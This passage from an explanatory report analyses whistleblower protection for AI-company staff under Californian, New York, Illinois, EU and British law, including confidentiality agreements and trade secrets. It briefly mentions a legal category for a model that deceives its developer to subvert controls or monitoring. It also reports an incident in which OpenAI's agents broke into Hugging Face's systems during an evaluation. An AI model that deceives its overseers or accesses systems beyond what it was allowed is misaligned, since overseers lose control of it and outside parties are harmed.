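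A separate clause protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" certain conduct, including anything the employee reasonably believes is "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" concerning public health, safety or welfare, or protection of the environment.

Oddly, the employee in version A who told an agency about the model would probably have no claim, while a colleague who told the company that the release was wrong, or refused to work on it, might have one. That colleague would still have to identify a clear mandate of public policy, and New Jersey's courts can be strict about which sources establish one. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that in 2014 the state's Supreme Court rejected the claim of an employee who had complained about patient care. He had relied on a professional association's code of ethics, his employer's handbook and its statement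 of residents' rights, but the court decided that he had not shown an objectively reasonable belief that his employer's conduct was incompatible with a clear mandate.

An AI company's voluntary safety policy looks a lot like an employer's handbook. If so, an employee who objected that the company had ignored its policy would have difficulty getting whistleblower protection in New Jersey, unless some law required the company to follow the policy.

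Version B is much easier. The Act expressly mentions deception of customers, investors and government bodies, so an employee who reported the false announcement would have a strong claim.

### Dismissal against public policy

An employee whom no statute protects may be able to rely on the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. LawAI explains that the rules vary widely by state, but that employers typically may not fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Whistleblowing often qualifies for this protection if it benefits the public, for example by making people safer or helping the authorities enforce the law.

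On that description, the employee in version A seems to have a respectable case, because the report was meant to protect the public from cyberattacks and went in confidence to an appropriate agency. But even a good lawyer might struggle to predict the result. The court would first have to decide what the relevant policy is. Almost everyone accepts that the public should be safe, but that policy is too general for an employer to work out whom it may fire. A policy that companies should not release models that can attack critical infrastructure is specific enough, but no law in version A contains it, so a judge may doubt that it is clearly established.

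Either side can cite existing statutes. A Californian employee could point to SB 53 as proof that the state wants to hear about dangerous models. The company could reply that the legislature chose carefully which dangers to include and which employees to protect, and that a court should not add to either. Both arguments are reasonable, and judges could well disagree on the same facts.

That uncertainty makes the claim less valuable even to an employee who would eventually win. LawAI prefers statutes for this reason and because they can protect a broader range of useful disclosures.

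### How SB 53 creates violations to report

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, and appointed a group of experts to advise on what should replace it. Their draft report included a section on protecting whistleblowers. SB 53 followed, and LawAI found that some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of SB 53.

The version of the bill that LawAI first analysed protected contractors as well as employees, and applied to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people. The final Act lowered that number to 50 but left out contractors. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

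SB 53 directly protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. It also helps other staff indirectly, by turning into legal duties several things that companies used to do voluntarily or not at all. LawAI describes the main ones. A large frontier developer, which is one with annual revenue above $500 million, must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and comply with it
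- publish a justification if it materially changes the framework
- publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model
- report any critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it
- report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- send the Office a summary of its risk assessments every quarter
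- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them.

Smaller frontier developers have some of these duties, including the duty to report incidents.

Breaking any of these duties violates a state statute, so section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports the breach. SB 53's whistleblower clause, also on FindLaw, explicitly preserves the right of "employees who are not covered employees" to report violations of the Act. A recruiter or an accountant who found evidence of a breach could report it with the same protection as a safety researcher.

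The governor's experts gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. When they wrote, the company might have broken no law. If a large frontier developer did the same thing in California today, and the policy was part of its framework, any of its employees could report a violation. An employee who knows that the company has publicly misdescribed its framework could also report a violation. LawAI writes that staff can correct such statements for the first time, though only by telling the authorities, not the public.

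The duty to report incidents is less useful for early warnings, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that LawAI lists require actual harm. These are harm from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth can occur before anyone has been hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

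A company's silence about an incident becomes a violation only when the relevant reporting deadline passes. Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that a model has deceived it in this way, and decides to tell nobody. If there is no imminent danger to life, the company doesn't break the reporting duty until 16 March. An employee who went to an agency on 5 March would be reporting an incident, but not yet a failure to report one. After the deadline, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company made no report, which may be hard to know inside a large organisation. LawAI suggests that companies therefore have a reason to tell their staff when they report an incident, so that nobody contacts the authorities needlessly.

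SB 53 also applies to few companies. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies will qualify as they train models with more computing power. Until a company qualifies, its staff can rely on section 1102.5 but not on any of SB 53's new duties.

Even at a company that qualifies, what employees can report depends largely on what the company promised. If its framework commits it to a particular test before each release, employees have something definite to report when it skips the test, but a promise of "appropriate" testing gives them very little. Companies therefore have some incentive to write vaguely, although the law requires them to publish a framework, and a regulator or journalist may notice if it is empty.

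In version B, the company's false announcement may break SB 53 as well as the Federal Trade Commission Act. Whether SB 53 helps the employee in version A depends on how the law defines catastrophic risk.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois have since passed laws closely modelled on SB 53. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides them first.

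New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. The governor signed the amendment making those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In late October, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still gave the effective date as January 2027.

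The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same duties as SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, publish their assessments of catastrophic risk when they deploy a model, and tell the truth about both. The main difference for whistleblowers is that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, so the company in the example above would be in breach by 4 March. As in California, the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

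The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause and creates no private right to sue over violations, but it leaves rights under existing law intact, including those under section 740. That section already protects an employee in New York who reports a breach of the RAISE Act, because the breach is a violation of law. It also protects any employee, and many contractors, who report dangers far below the level of a catastrophe. The lack of a whistleblower clause may therefore make little difference to protection against retaliation. But staff in New York lack the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide.

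Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Its deadlines for reporting incidents are the same as New York's, 72 hours and 24 hours. Large developers don't have to publish and follow a framework, or hire an auditor, until 1 January 2028. Until then, an employee who discovers that a company has ignored its own safety policy may not be able to report it as a breach of the Illinois framework duty, although the company may be breaking Californian law.

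Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 315 has its own whistleblower clause. Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires a catastrophic risk and covers only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California needed such a clause because its general statute does not protect reports of danger. Illinois's general statute already protected them, for all employees and with no minimum number of deaths, so the new clause covers a narrower range of dangers than the law Illinois already had.

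Section 20 may also be hard to enforce. SB 53 lets an employee seek an injunction and recover legal fees, but the Illinois legislature left those provisions out. The Act also creates no private right of action, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties only for other failures, such as missing a reporting deadline. An employee who suffered retaliation would probably have to sue under the general Whistleblower Act instead.

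SB 315 also amends that Act, adding a paragraph, 15(e), that forbids any employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of SB 315. The paragraph covers all employees and, unlike the main paragraphs of section 15, doesn't say who must receive the disclosure, so an employee could argue that it protects a report to a journalist. The company could answer that "any violation" requires a real violation, whereas the older paragraphs protect a mistaken belief held in good faith. Anyone reporting to a government agency would do better to rely on the older paragraphs.

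SB 315 has a smaller problem with confidentiality. It exempts "any covered employee report made under Section 30" from freedom of information requests, but section 30 covers how the Act relates to other laws, and the whistleblower clause is section 20. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the legislature should correct it before employees send in reports they expect to stay secret.

### The test case in three states

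The table assumes that the company is a large frontier developer and fired the employee for reporting to the agency. It also assumes that the employee works in the state concerned and reasonably believed the evaluation.

| State law | Version A: nothing false said | Version B: test results misstated |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 alone | Probably not: no clear violation to report | Probably: deceiving customers breaks federal law |
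| California, section 1102.5 and SB 53 together | Turns on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | Probably: section 1102.5 applies anyway, and the announcement may also break SB 53 |
| New York, section 740 | Probably, if the employee told a supervisor first or an exception applies | Probably, on the same condition, as a report of a violation, a danger or both |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Probably, with no need to tell the company first | Probably, as a report of a violation, a danger or both |

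The broadest protection is therefore in states where fewer AI staff work. A state's employment law generally protects those who work there, so an engineer in San Francisco usually could not rely on New York's section 740 just because the company also had an office in Manhattan.

Remote work can give colleagues different legal protection for the same report. The Illinois Whistleblower Act applies to any business with at least one employee in the state. If two evaluators at a Californian company ran a test together, one in San Francisco and the other from home in Chicago, and both reported the result to the same federal agency, the Chicago evaluator would have a claim in version A under the Illinois Act. The San Francisco evaluator would have to rely on SB 53 or the common law.

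The stricter deadlines in New York and Illinois might still help staff in California. The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so it will bind most large Californian companies. Section 1102.5 protects reports about violations of a "state or federal statute", without specifying that the state must be California. On a literal reading, an engineer in San Francisco who learned that the company had missed New York's 72-hour deadline could report that as a violation nearly two weeks before the Californian deadline expired. A company would no doubt argue that the legislature meant only California statutes.

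## Checking a warning against European Union and British law

EU law still protects only reports of breaches, but the AI Act now requires developers of the most capable models to deal with serious risks, so neglecting a danger can itself be a breach. British law protects reports of danger even when no law has been broken, much as the American "substantial and specific danger" standard does, but a danger that has not yet arisen must be "likely".

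### What the EU counts as a breach

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, the EU's general whistleblower law, covers reports about breaches of EU law in ten listed areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection and the security of network and information systems. It also covers breaches that affect the EU's finances or its internal market. It does not cover a danger that no EU rule addresses.

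However, the Directive's definition of a breach includes lawful acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of a rule. Suppose a law imposed safety duties on any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a company trained two models just below the limit and combined them to avoid the duties. An employee could report this as a breach even if the company had complied with the letter of the law. In a guide for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Koivula and Koch describe this as covering the "spirit of the law". California's section 1102.5 has no such wording.

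The Directive covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have not happened yet but are "very likely to occur", and about attempts to conceal a breach. The whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope.

The Directive protects many more people than Californian law does. It covers the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, former staff, job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment, and people who work under a company's contractors or suppliers. An outside specialist whom an AI company pays to test a model could therefore qualify in France but probably not in California. The Directive also protects a business that the reporter owns or works for, and it counts early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. A small testing firm could therefore have a claim if an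 AI company ended its contract early because one of the firm's staff had reported a breach.

Protection also covers colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, whereas SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not cover family members, according to LawAI.

The reporter may go to the company first or straight to a public authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of that. The Directive protects someone who goes public only if at least one of these conditions holds:

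- the person has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit
- the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage
- the person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or would probably achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

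The second condition could matter for AI, because a company can't recall a model once it has published the weights. An employee who learned of a serious breach the day before such a release might be able to go straight to a journalist.

A directive binds governments rather than private companies, so an employee sues under the national law that implements it. Koivula and Koch report that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025, but that the European Commission had found weaknesses in several of these laws, including in the range of breaches they cover.

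National laws can also go further than the Directive. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers likely dangers to anyone's health or safety, and French law covers threats to the general interest. Staff in Dublin or Paris may therefore be protected when they report a danger that breaks no law, even if the Directive does not protect them.

### How the AI Act makes some dangers reportable

A single sentence in the AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), connects it to the Directive. According to *Article 87*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, the Directive applies to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them.

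Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date under *Article 113*. None of the exceptions to that date covers Article 87. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive covered the AI Act before then because the Act is a product safety law. But according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission's position was that protection would not apply automatically until August 2026.

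An amendment in July 2026 did not change that date. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the Act's main duties days before they were due to start. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that obligations the amendment did not specifically address kept their starting dates. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 87.

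The amendment limits what some staff can report. The duties for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, now begin in December 2027. An employee who finds today that a recruitment system would fail to meet those duties has not found a breach. The employee might be able to report the problem shortly before the duties begin, if a breach is very likely by then.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to:

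- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- record and report serious incidents
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

A systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models will cause widespread harm in the EU, for example to public health, safety or security. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The Commission can designate other models.

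This makes many otherwise lawful dangers reportable. Unlike in California, the duty to mitigate comes from the Act itself, so a company can't avoid it by writing a vague safety policy.

The harm doesn't have to be probable either. If a company never assessed a systemic risk that its staff put at one in a hundred, it has already broken its duty. The Directive's phrase "very likely to occur" applies to future breaches, not to the harm that might follow from them.

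On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. Three weeks later it sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Misleading answers can lead to a fine, so staff who know an answer is false have a further breach to report.

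### Dangers that still fall outside EU law

Article 55 requires a company to mitigate risks, but not to eliminate them. A company that tested its model, added safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable may have complied even if its own evaluators strongly disagree. An employee who reported that the company ignored a test result would have a better claim than one who reported that it should have been more cautious.

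Article 55 also does not cover some dangerous models. A specialised tool for designing proteins might help someone make a biological weapon, but it may not count as a general-purpose model. The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Directive leaves national security to the member states.

The most disputed case is danger before release. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But Article 55 expressly mentions systemic risks from a model's development. An employee could argue that a company must therefore start mitigating those risks before release. The company could answer that the Act does not apply to anything it does in the laboratory. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether reports of risks that arise only from a company's internal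 use of a model would qualify for protection.

The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, may lead to an answer. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that such incidents were the first test of the Act's enforcement. The AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, said formal cases could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Until someone settles the question, staff who report a dangerous test can argue that they reasonably believed the Act applied, since even specialists disagree.

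### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office launched an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. AIWI, which helped draft its policies, calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a model provider can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

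According to eucrim, the Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the reporter within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It should then give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. AIWI adds that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

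The Office invites more reports than the law protects. AIWI quotes the Office as welcoming information about activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as well as possible violations of the Act. But the Directive protects only people who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach. Someone who used the tool to report a lawful danger might have to rely on anonymity alone, which would offer little protection if only five people had seen the evaluation.

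Koivula and Koch think reports to national authorities probably carry the strongest protection, because member states had not yet built the AI Act into their reporting systems when the two were writing. The Directive, however, protects reports to EU bodies on the same conditions as reports to national authorities.

The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the tool. The investigation of OpenAI does not show how useful the tool is, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident itself.

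### The test case under EU law

In version A of the test case, EU law would probably protect an employee who worked in the EU, if the model was on the EU market and counted as a model with systemic risk. Given the evaluation results and the weak safeguards, the employee could reasonably believe that the company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

The company would probably reply that it tested the model and added safeguards, and that tens of millions of dollars is a small loss for an economy the size of the EU's. The expected damage to infrastructure is therefore the more important part of the report, and the employee should describe it in detail and name Article 55.

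Version B is stronger because a false announcement about safety tests may break EU rules against misleading consumers, and the Directive covers consumer protection. If the company also gave the false results to the AI Office, the employee could report that as well.

### British protection for reports of danger

Section 43B of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 lists the subjects that a worker may report, including crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and damage to the environment. The Employment Tribunal's *Mr David Raw v Force Contracting Services Ltd* quotes another, which is information tending to show that "the health or safety of any individual" has been, is being or is likely to be endangered. This subject requires no wrongdoing. A danger to one person is enough, and it does not have to arise in Britain.

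The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show the danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth LB* (2018) that a disclosure must also contain enough specific facts to be capable of showing one of the listed matters. A worker who wrote only that a model is unsafe would probably fail this test, while one who described the evaluation results would probably pass.

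The conditions become stricter as the report moves further from the employer. A worker can tell the employer without meeting any further test. To report to a regulator on the government's list of "prescribed persons", the worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true. Wider disclosures, such as those to the press, must usually also be reasonable in all the circumstances and not made for personal gain, among other conditions.

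Britain has no general AI regulator, so the choice of agency could decide the case. A worker with a warning about an advanced model might naturally take it to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models. As under the American contractor statutes, the easier conditions apply only if the body is on the list. Otherwise the worker would have to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures.

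### How likely a danger must be

The usual starting point is *Kraus v Penna*, a 2003 decision of the Employment Appeal Tribunal. Kraus, a human resources consultant, had warned that a client company, Syltone, might break employment law in a reorganisation. According to Casemine's *Kraus v. Penna Plc & Anor*, the tribunal read "likely" as "probable" or "more probable than not", and considered the warning speculative.

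In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal overruled another part of that decision. It held that a worker who reasonably believes something is a crime can still be protected if they are wrong about the law. It did not change the meaning of "likely".

A strict reading of *Kraus* would exclude many of the warnings that AI staff most want to give. Suppose an employee has good reason to think there is a 2% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths, but the attack will probably never happen. If the employee has to show that the attack itself is more likely than not, the law does not protect the report, even though it protects a report of a probable minor injury.

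However, *Kraus* concerned a different part of section 43B. Kraus was predicting a breach of a legal obligation, which either happens or does not. The test in the health and safety clause is whether someone is likely to be endangered, and people can be in danger even if they will probably escape unhurt.

Laurence Wilson's *Whistleblowing and interim relief* (2026) describes the case of Brandon Duffy, a hotel worker who said he had told his manager about fire escape doors left open. The hotel dismissed him three days later. A tribunal would be unlikely to ask a worker with an ordinary safety complaint like this one to show that a fire or a break-in was more likely than not.

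On this reading, an employee could say after a release that the model "is being" used in a way that endangers people, or that its availability already endangers them, without relying on the word "likely". Before a release, the employee would need to show that the company would probably go ahead and so create the danger.

The employee could also cite *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), which shows that "likely" does not always mean a probability above 50%. In that case, the House of Lords interpreted "likely" in disability discrimination law as "could well happen". But the word may mean something different in another statute, and a 2% chance might not satisfy even the "could well happen" test.

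The company would be right to say that the law must set some minimum probability, because almost every product creates some tiny danger. A tribunal might well reject a report about a one-in-a-billion risk. But the minimum does not have to be 50%, and the distinction between danger and harm seems to fit the words of the statute better. British courts do not appear to have decided how the statute applies to an improbable catastrophe.

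In version A, the employee may satisfy even the strict reading. The safeguards are weak and the model is already on the market, so it could be reasonable to believe that someone will probably use it for an attack that endangers people. This is harder to argue if the expected attacks would cost money without threatening anyone's safety. In version B, the employee can also report the false announcement as a probable breach of consumer law or, if it was dishonest, as a possible fraud.

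### Staff of American companies

An American company has to follow these employment laws for staff in its European offices. Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive covers people who work in the EU under a non-EU contract, as well as people outside the EU whose contract is under EU law. AIWI describes the protection more narrowly, as applying to people with contracts under EU law. The broader view seems right for someone who normally works in the EU, because EU rules prevent an employer from removing the employee's mandatory local protections by choosing foreign law for the contract.

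Under *Lawson v Serco* (2006), British protection against unfair dismissal likewise normally covers people who work in Great Britain. It also covers some people who work abroad but have strong connections to Britain. A contract clause choosing Californian law does not remove this statutory right. An employee at Google DeepMind's London headquarters can therefore rely on section 43B even though the parent company is American.

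The table applies when the employee has an ordinary local contract with an American company, the model is on the EU market and has systemic risk, and the report went to a suitable authority.

| Where the employee works | Relevant law | Version A: nothing false said | Version B: test results misstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | Irish law, including the EU Directive | Probably, as a failure to mitigate systemic risk or as a danger | Probably, and more strongly |
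| London | Employment Rights Act, section 43B | Arguably, depending on how a tribunal reads "likely" | Probably |
| San Francisco | Neither EU nor British law | No European protection | No European protection |

The employee in San Francisco can still send a report to the AI Office. AIWI recommends considering this for the Office's expertise and confidentiality, but warns that it brings no EU protection against retaliation. It adds that American securities laws might help if the company had misled its shareholders, though that requires a separate procedure. California's section 1102.5 would not help, because it does not cover breaches of foreign law. An engineer in California who correctly reported a breach of the AI Act, and nothing else, could therefore have no protection.

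## Confidentiality agreements, equity and trade secrets

A company that is barred from firing someone for making a report may still be able to sue them for it. AI companies often require staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, promising to keep the company's information confidential. Some have also used non-disparagement agreements, in which a worker promises not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. Trade secret law also lets companies sue people who disclose valuable secrets.

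If the evaluator in Chicago reports the model in version A of the test case to a federal agency, the Illinois Whistleblower Act probably bars the company from firing them. The company could instead sue for damages, claiming that the report broke the nondisclosure agreement. A court might treat that lawsuit as retaliation or refuse to enforce the agreement, but the evaluator would first have to hire a lawyer.

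American law generally lets adults sign away their rights unless the contract would violate an important public policy. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce nondisclosure agreements against genuine whistleblowers for this reason, but that an agreement can be a powerful deterrent even when a court might not enforce it. Companies that don't want to silence anyone may also adopt very broad agreements as a precaution, and these deter staff just as much.

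### OpenAI's exit agreements

Technology companies often pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests" once the employee has worked long enough to earn it. OpenAI used vested equity to persuade departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety to develop its models faster. On 11 May he revealed on LessWrong, an online forum, that he had refused to sign the agreement, and that the equity he had given up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. According to AIWI, news outlets estimated that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't sure what he would want to say. He still had to comply with the confidentiality agreement he had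 signed when he joined.

Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper described the exit agreement in Vox. According to her report, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives" or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement risked losing their vested equity.

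The ban on mentioning the agreement helps explain why so few people knew about it. AIWI traces the threat to equity to 2017, and quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that everyone had signed until Kokotajlo refused. Someone considering joining OpenAI could not have learned about the exit terms from anyone who had signed them.

These agreements may not have been valid. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and employees could have argued that OpenAI was offering them only what they had already earned. OpenAI might have answered that its equity documents had always included this condition. Few people would risk most of their savings to test the question in court.

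The day after Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. Business Insider reported that one of them, dated 10 April 2023, showed that Altman had signed the incorporation documents that gave the company the power to take back vested equity, though his signature does not prove that he had read every clause.

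On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" any vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). Kokotajlo therefore appears to have kept his equity. The company also released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

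AIWI found only five people who had publicly confirmed their release, although more than 500 may have signed. That is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, since people who were released had no need to announce it.

### Other companies' agreements

Anthropic's standard severance agreements had contained similar terms. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce them against former staff who had already signed.

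Much less is known about most other companies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies up to 10 points for making clear that their agreements do not prevent staff from raising safety concerns. AIWI reports that in the January 2026 edition Anthropic scored 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0. A score of 0 means the company has not publicly disclosed any such protection. Its contracts may still allow staff to raise concerns, but an employee would have to read them to find out.

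Voluntary changes are also easy to reverse. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promises did not change the law, so any other AI company could propose equally broad terms.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers at OpenAI asked the SEC to act against the company's agreements. They relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to "impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. A company breaks the rule even by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report, under the text in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. The rule is not limited to listed companies, and Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, observed that its wording could seemingly apply to anyone.

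The whistleblowers' lawyers summarised their allegations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

- banned disparagement without an exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC
- required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities
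- required staff to keep the agreements themselves confidential
- made staff give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. An employee who gives up the right to such an award has much less reason to risk a career by reporting.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, to fine the company for each improper one, and to make it tell past and current staff about their right to report. AIWI found no public disclosure of any SEC action. The SEC may have investigated and taken no action, or it may still be investigating.

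The complaint had more visible effects in Congress. Five senators wrote to Altman in July 2024. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked him how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

Even a successful complaint would have done little for staff who want to report lawful dangers. Rule 21F-17 protects only communications with the SEC about possible securities violations. In version B of the test case, the rule could stop the company from using a nondisclosure agreement to block a report that the company had misled investors. In version A, there is probably no securities violation to report. A company could satisfy the rule by adding a sentence to its nondisclosure agreement that permits reports of securities violations to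 the SEC, and still forbid its engineers to tell the FBI about a dangerous model.

The penalties may also be too small to worry a large AI company. In the first case under the rule, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower.

### Trade secrets and the "suspected violation of law"

A company that can't rely on a contract may still be able to rely on trade secret law. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The results of an internal safety evaluation could well qualify, because a rival could learn from them which safeguards fail. The case is stronger if the results include the jailbreaking method or details of how the company built the model.

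An employee who discloses a trade secret without permission may face a civil lawsuit or, in some cases, prosecution. In the test case, prosecution seems unlikely and a lawsuit is the more realistic threat. The federal offence of trade secret theft, in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, carries up to 10 years in prison, but it requires that the person intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intend or know that the offence will injure the owner. An employee who quietly warns a government agency would not normally intend to benefit anyone economically.

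Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given whistleblowers immunity from both kinds of liability, under state as well as federal trade secret law. A report qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The person makes the disclosure in confidence.
2. It goes to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney.
3. Its only purpose is "reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

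The employee in version B can probably meet all three conditions, because the test results are the evidence that the company's announcement was false. The employee in version A was just as discreet and told the same agency about the same model, but meets only the first two conditions because they have no violation to report.

Most whistleblower statutes have the same gap. New York and Illinois have closed it in their own laws, but neither state can grant immunity from a claim under the federal trade secret statute. The Chicago evaluator could therefore have a good claim for wrongful dismissal and still have to defend a trade secret lawsuit over the same report.

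The evaluator would have some good arguments. The Act requires only a "suspected" violation and doesn't say the suspicion must be reasonable, so an employee who honestly thought the release might break one of America's broad criminal statutes could claim immunity. A company might also struggle to prove that it lost money because an agency received a confidential report. But an employee worried about the danger rather than the law would find it hard to say that their only purpose was to report a violation.

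Congress does not seem to have considered this problem in 2016. The previous exception applied to the federal criminal provisions and covered reports of a suspected violation to a government body with authority over that violation. The new immunity removed the need to pick the right agency and extended protection to civil claims, but it still requires a suspected violation.

The Act also has a separate immunity for documents filed in court under seal, which does not mention a violation. Read literally, this would let the employee in version A put the evaluation results in a sealed complaint but not show them to the lawyer drafting it. A court would probably try to avoid this odd result.

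Some other details matter to AI staff:

- The immunity extends to contractors and consultants, whom California's section 1102.5 leaves out.
- It does not excuse someone who obtained the material unlawfully, for example by breaking into a restricted system.
- It applies to trade secret claims and does not mention claims for breach of contract.
- Employers must describe the immunity in any confidentiality agreement, or refer to a policy document that sets out how to report suspected violations. An employer that fails to do so cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who received no notice.

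The notice helps staff who have discovered a crime, but those who have discovered a danger that breaks no law may read it as a warning to stay quiet.

### Would the federal bill close the gap?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar employers from retaliating against workers for reporting a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. In version A, the company could no longer fire the employee for reporting to a suitable agency, but it is less clear whether it could still sue the employee.

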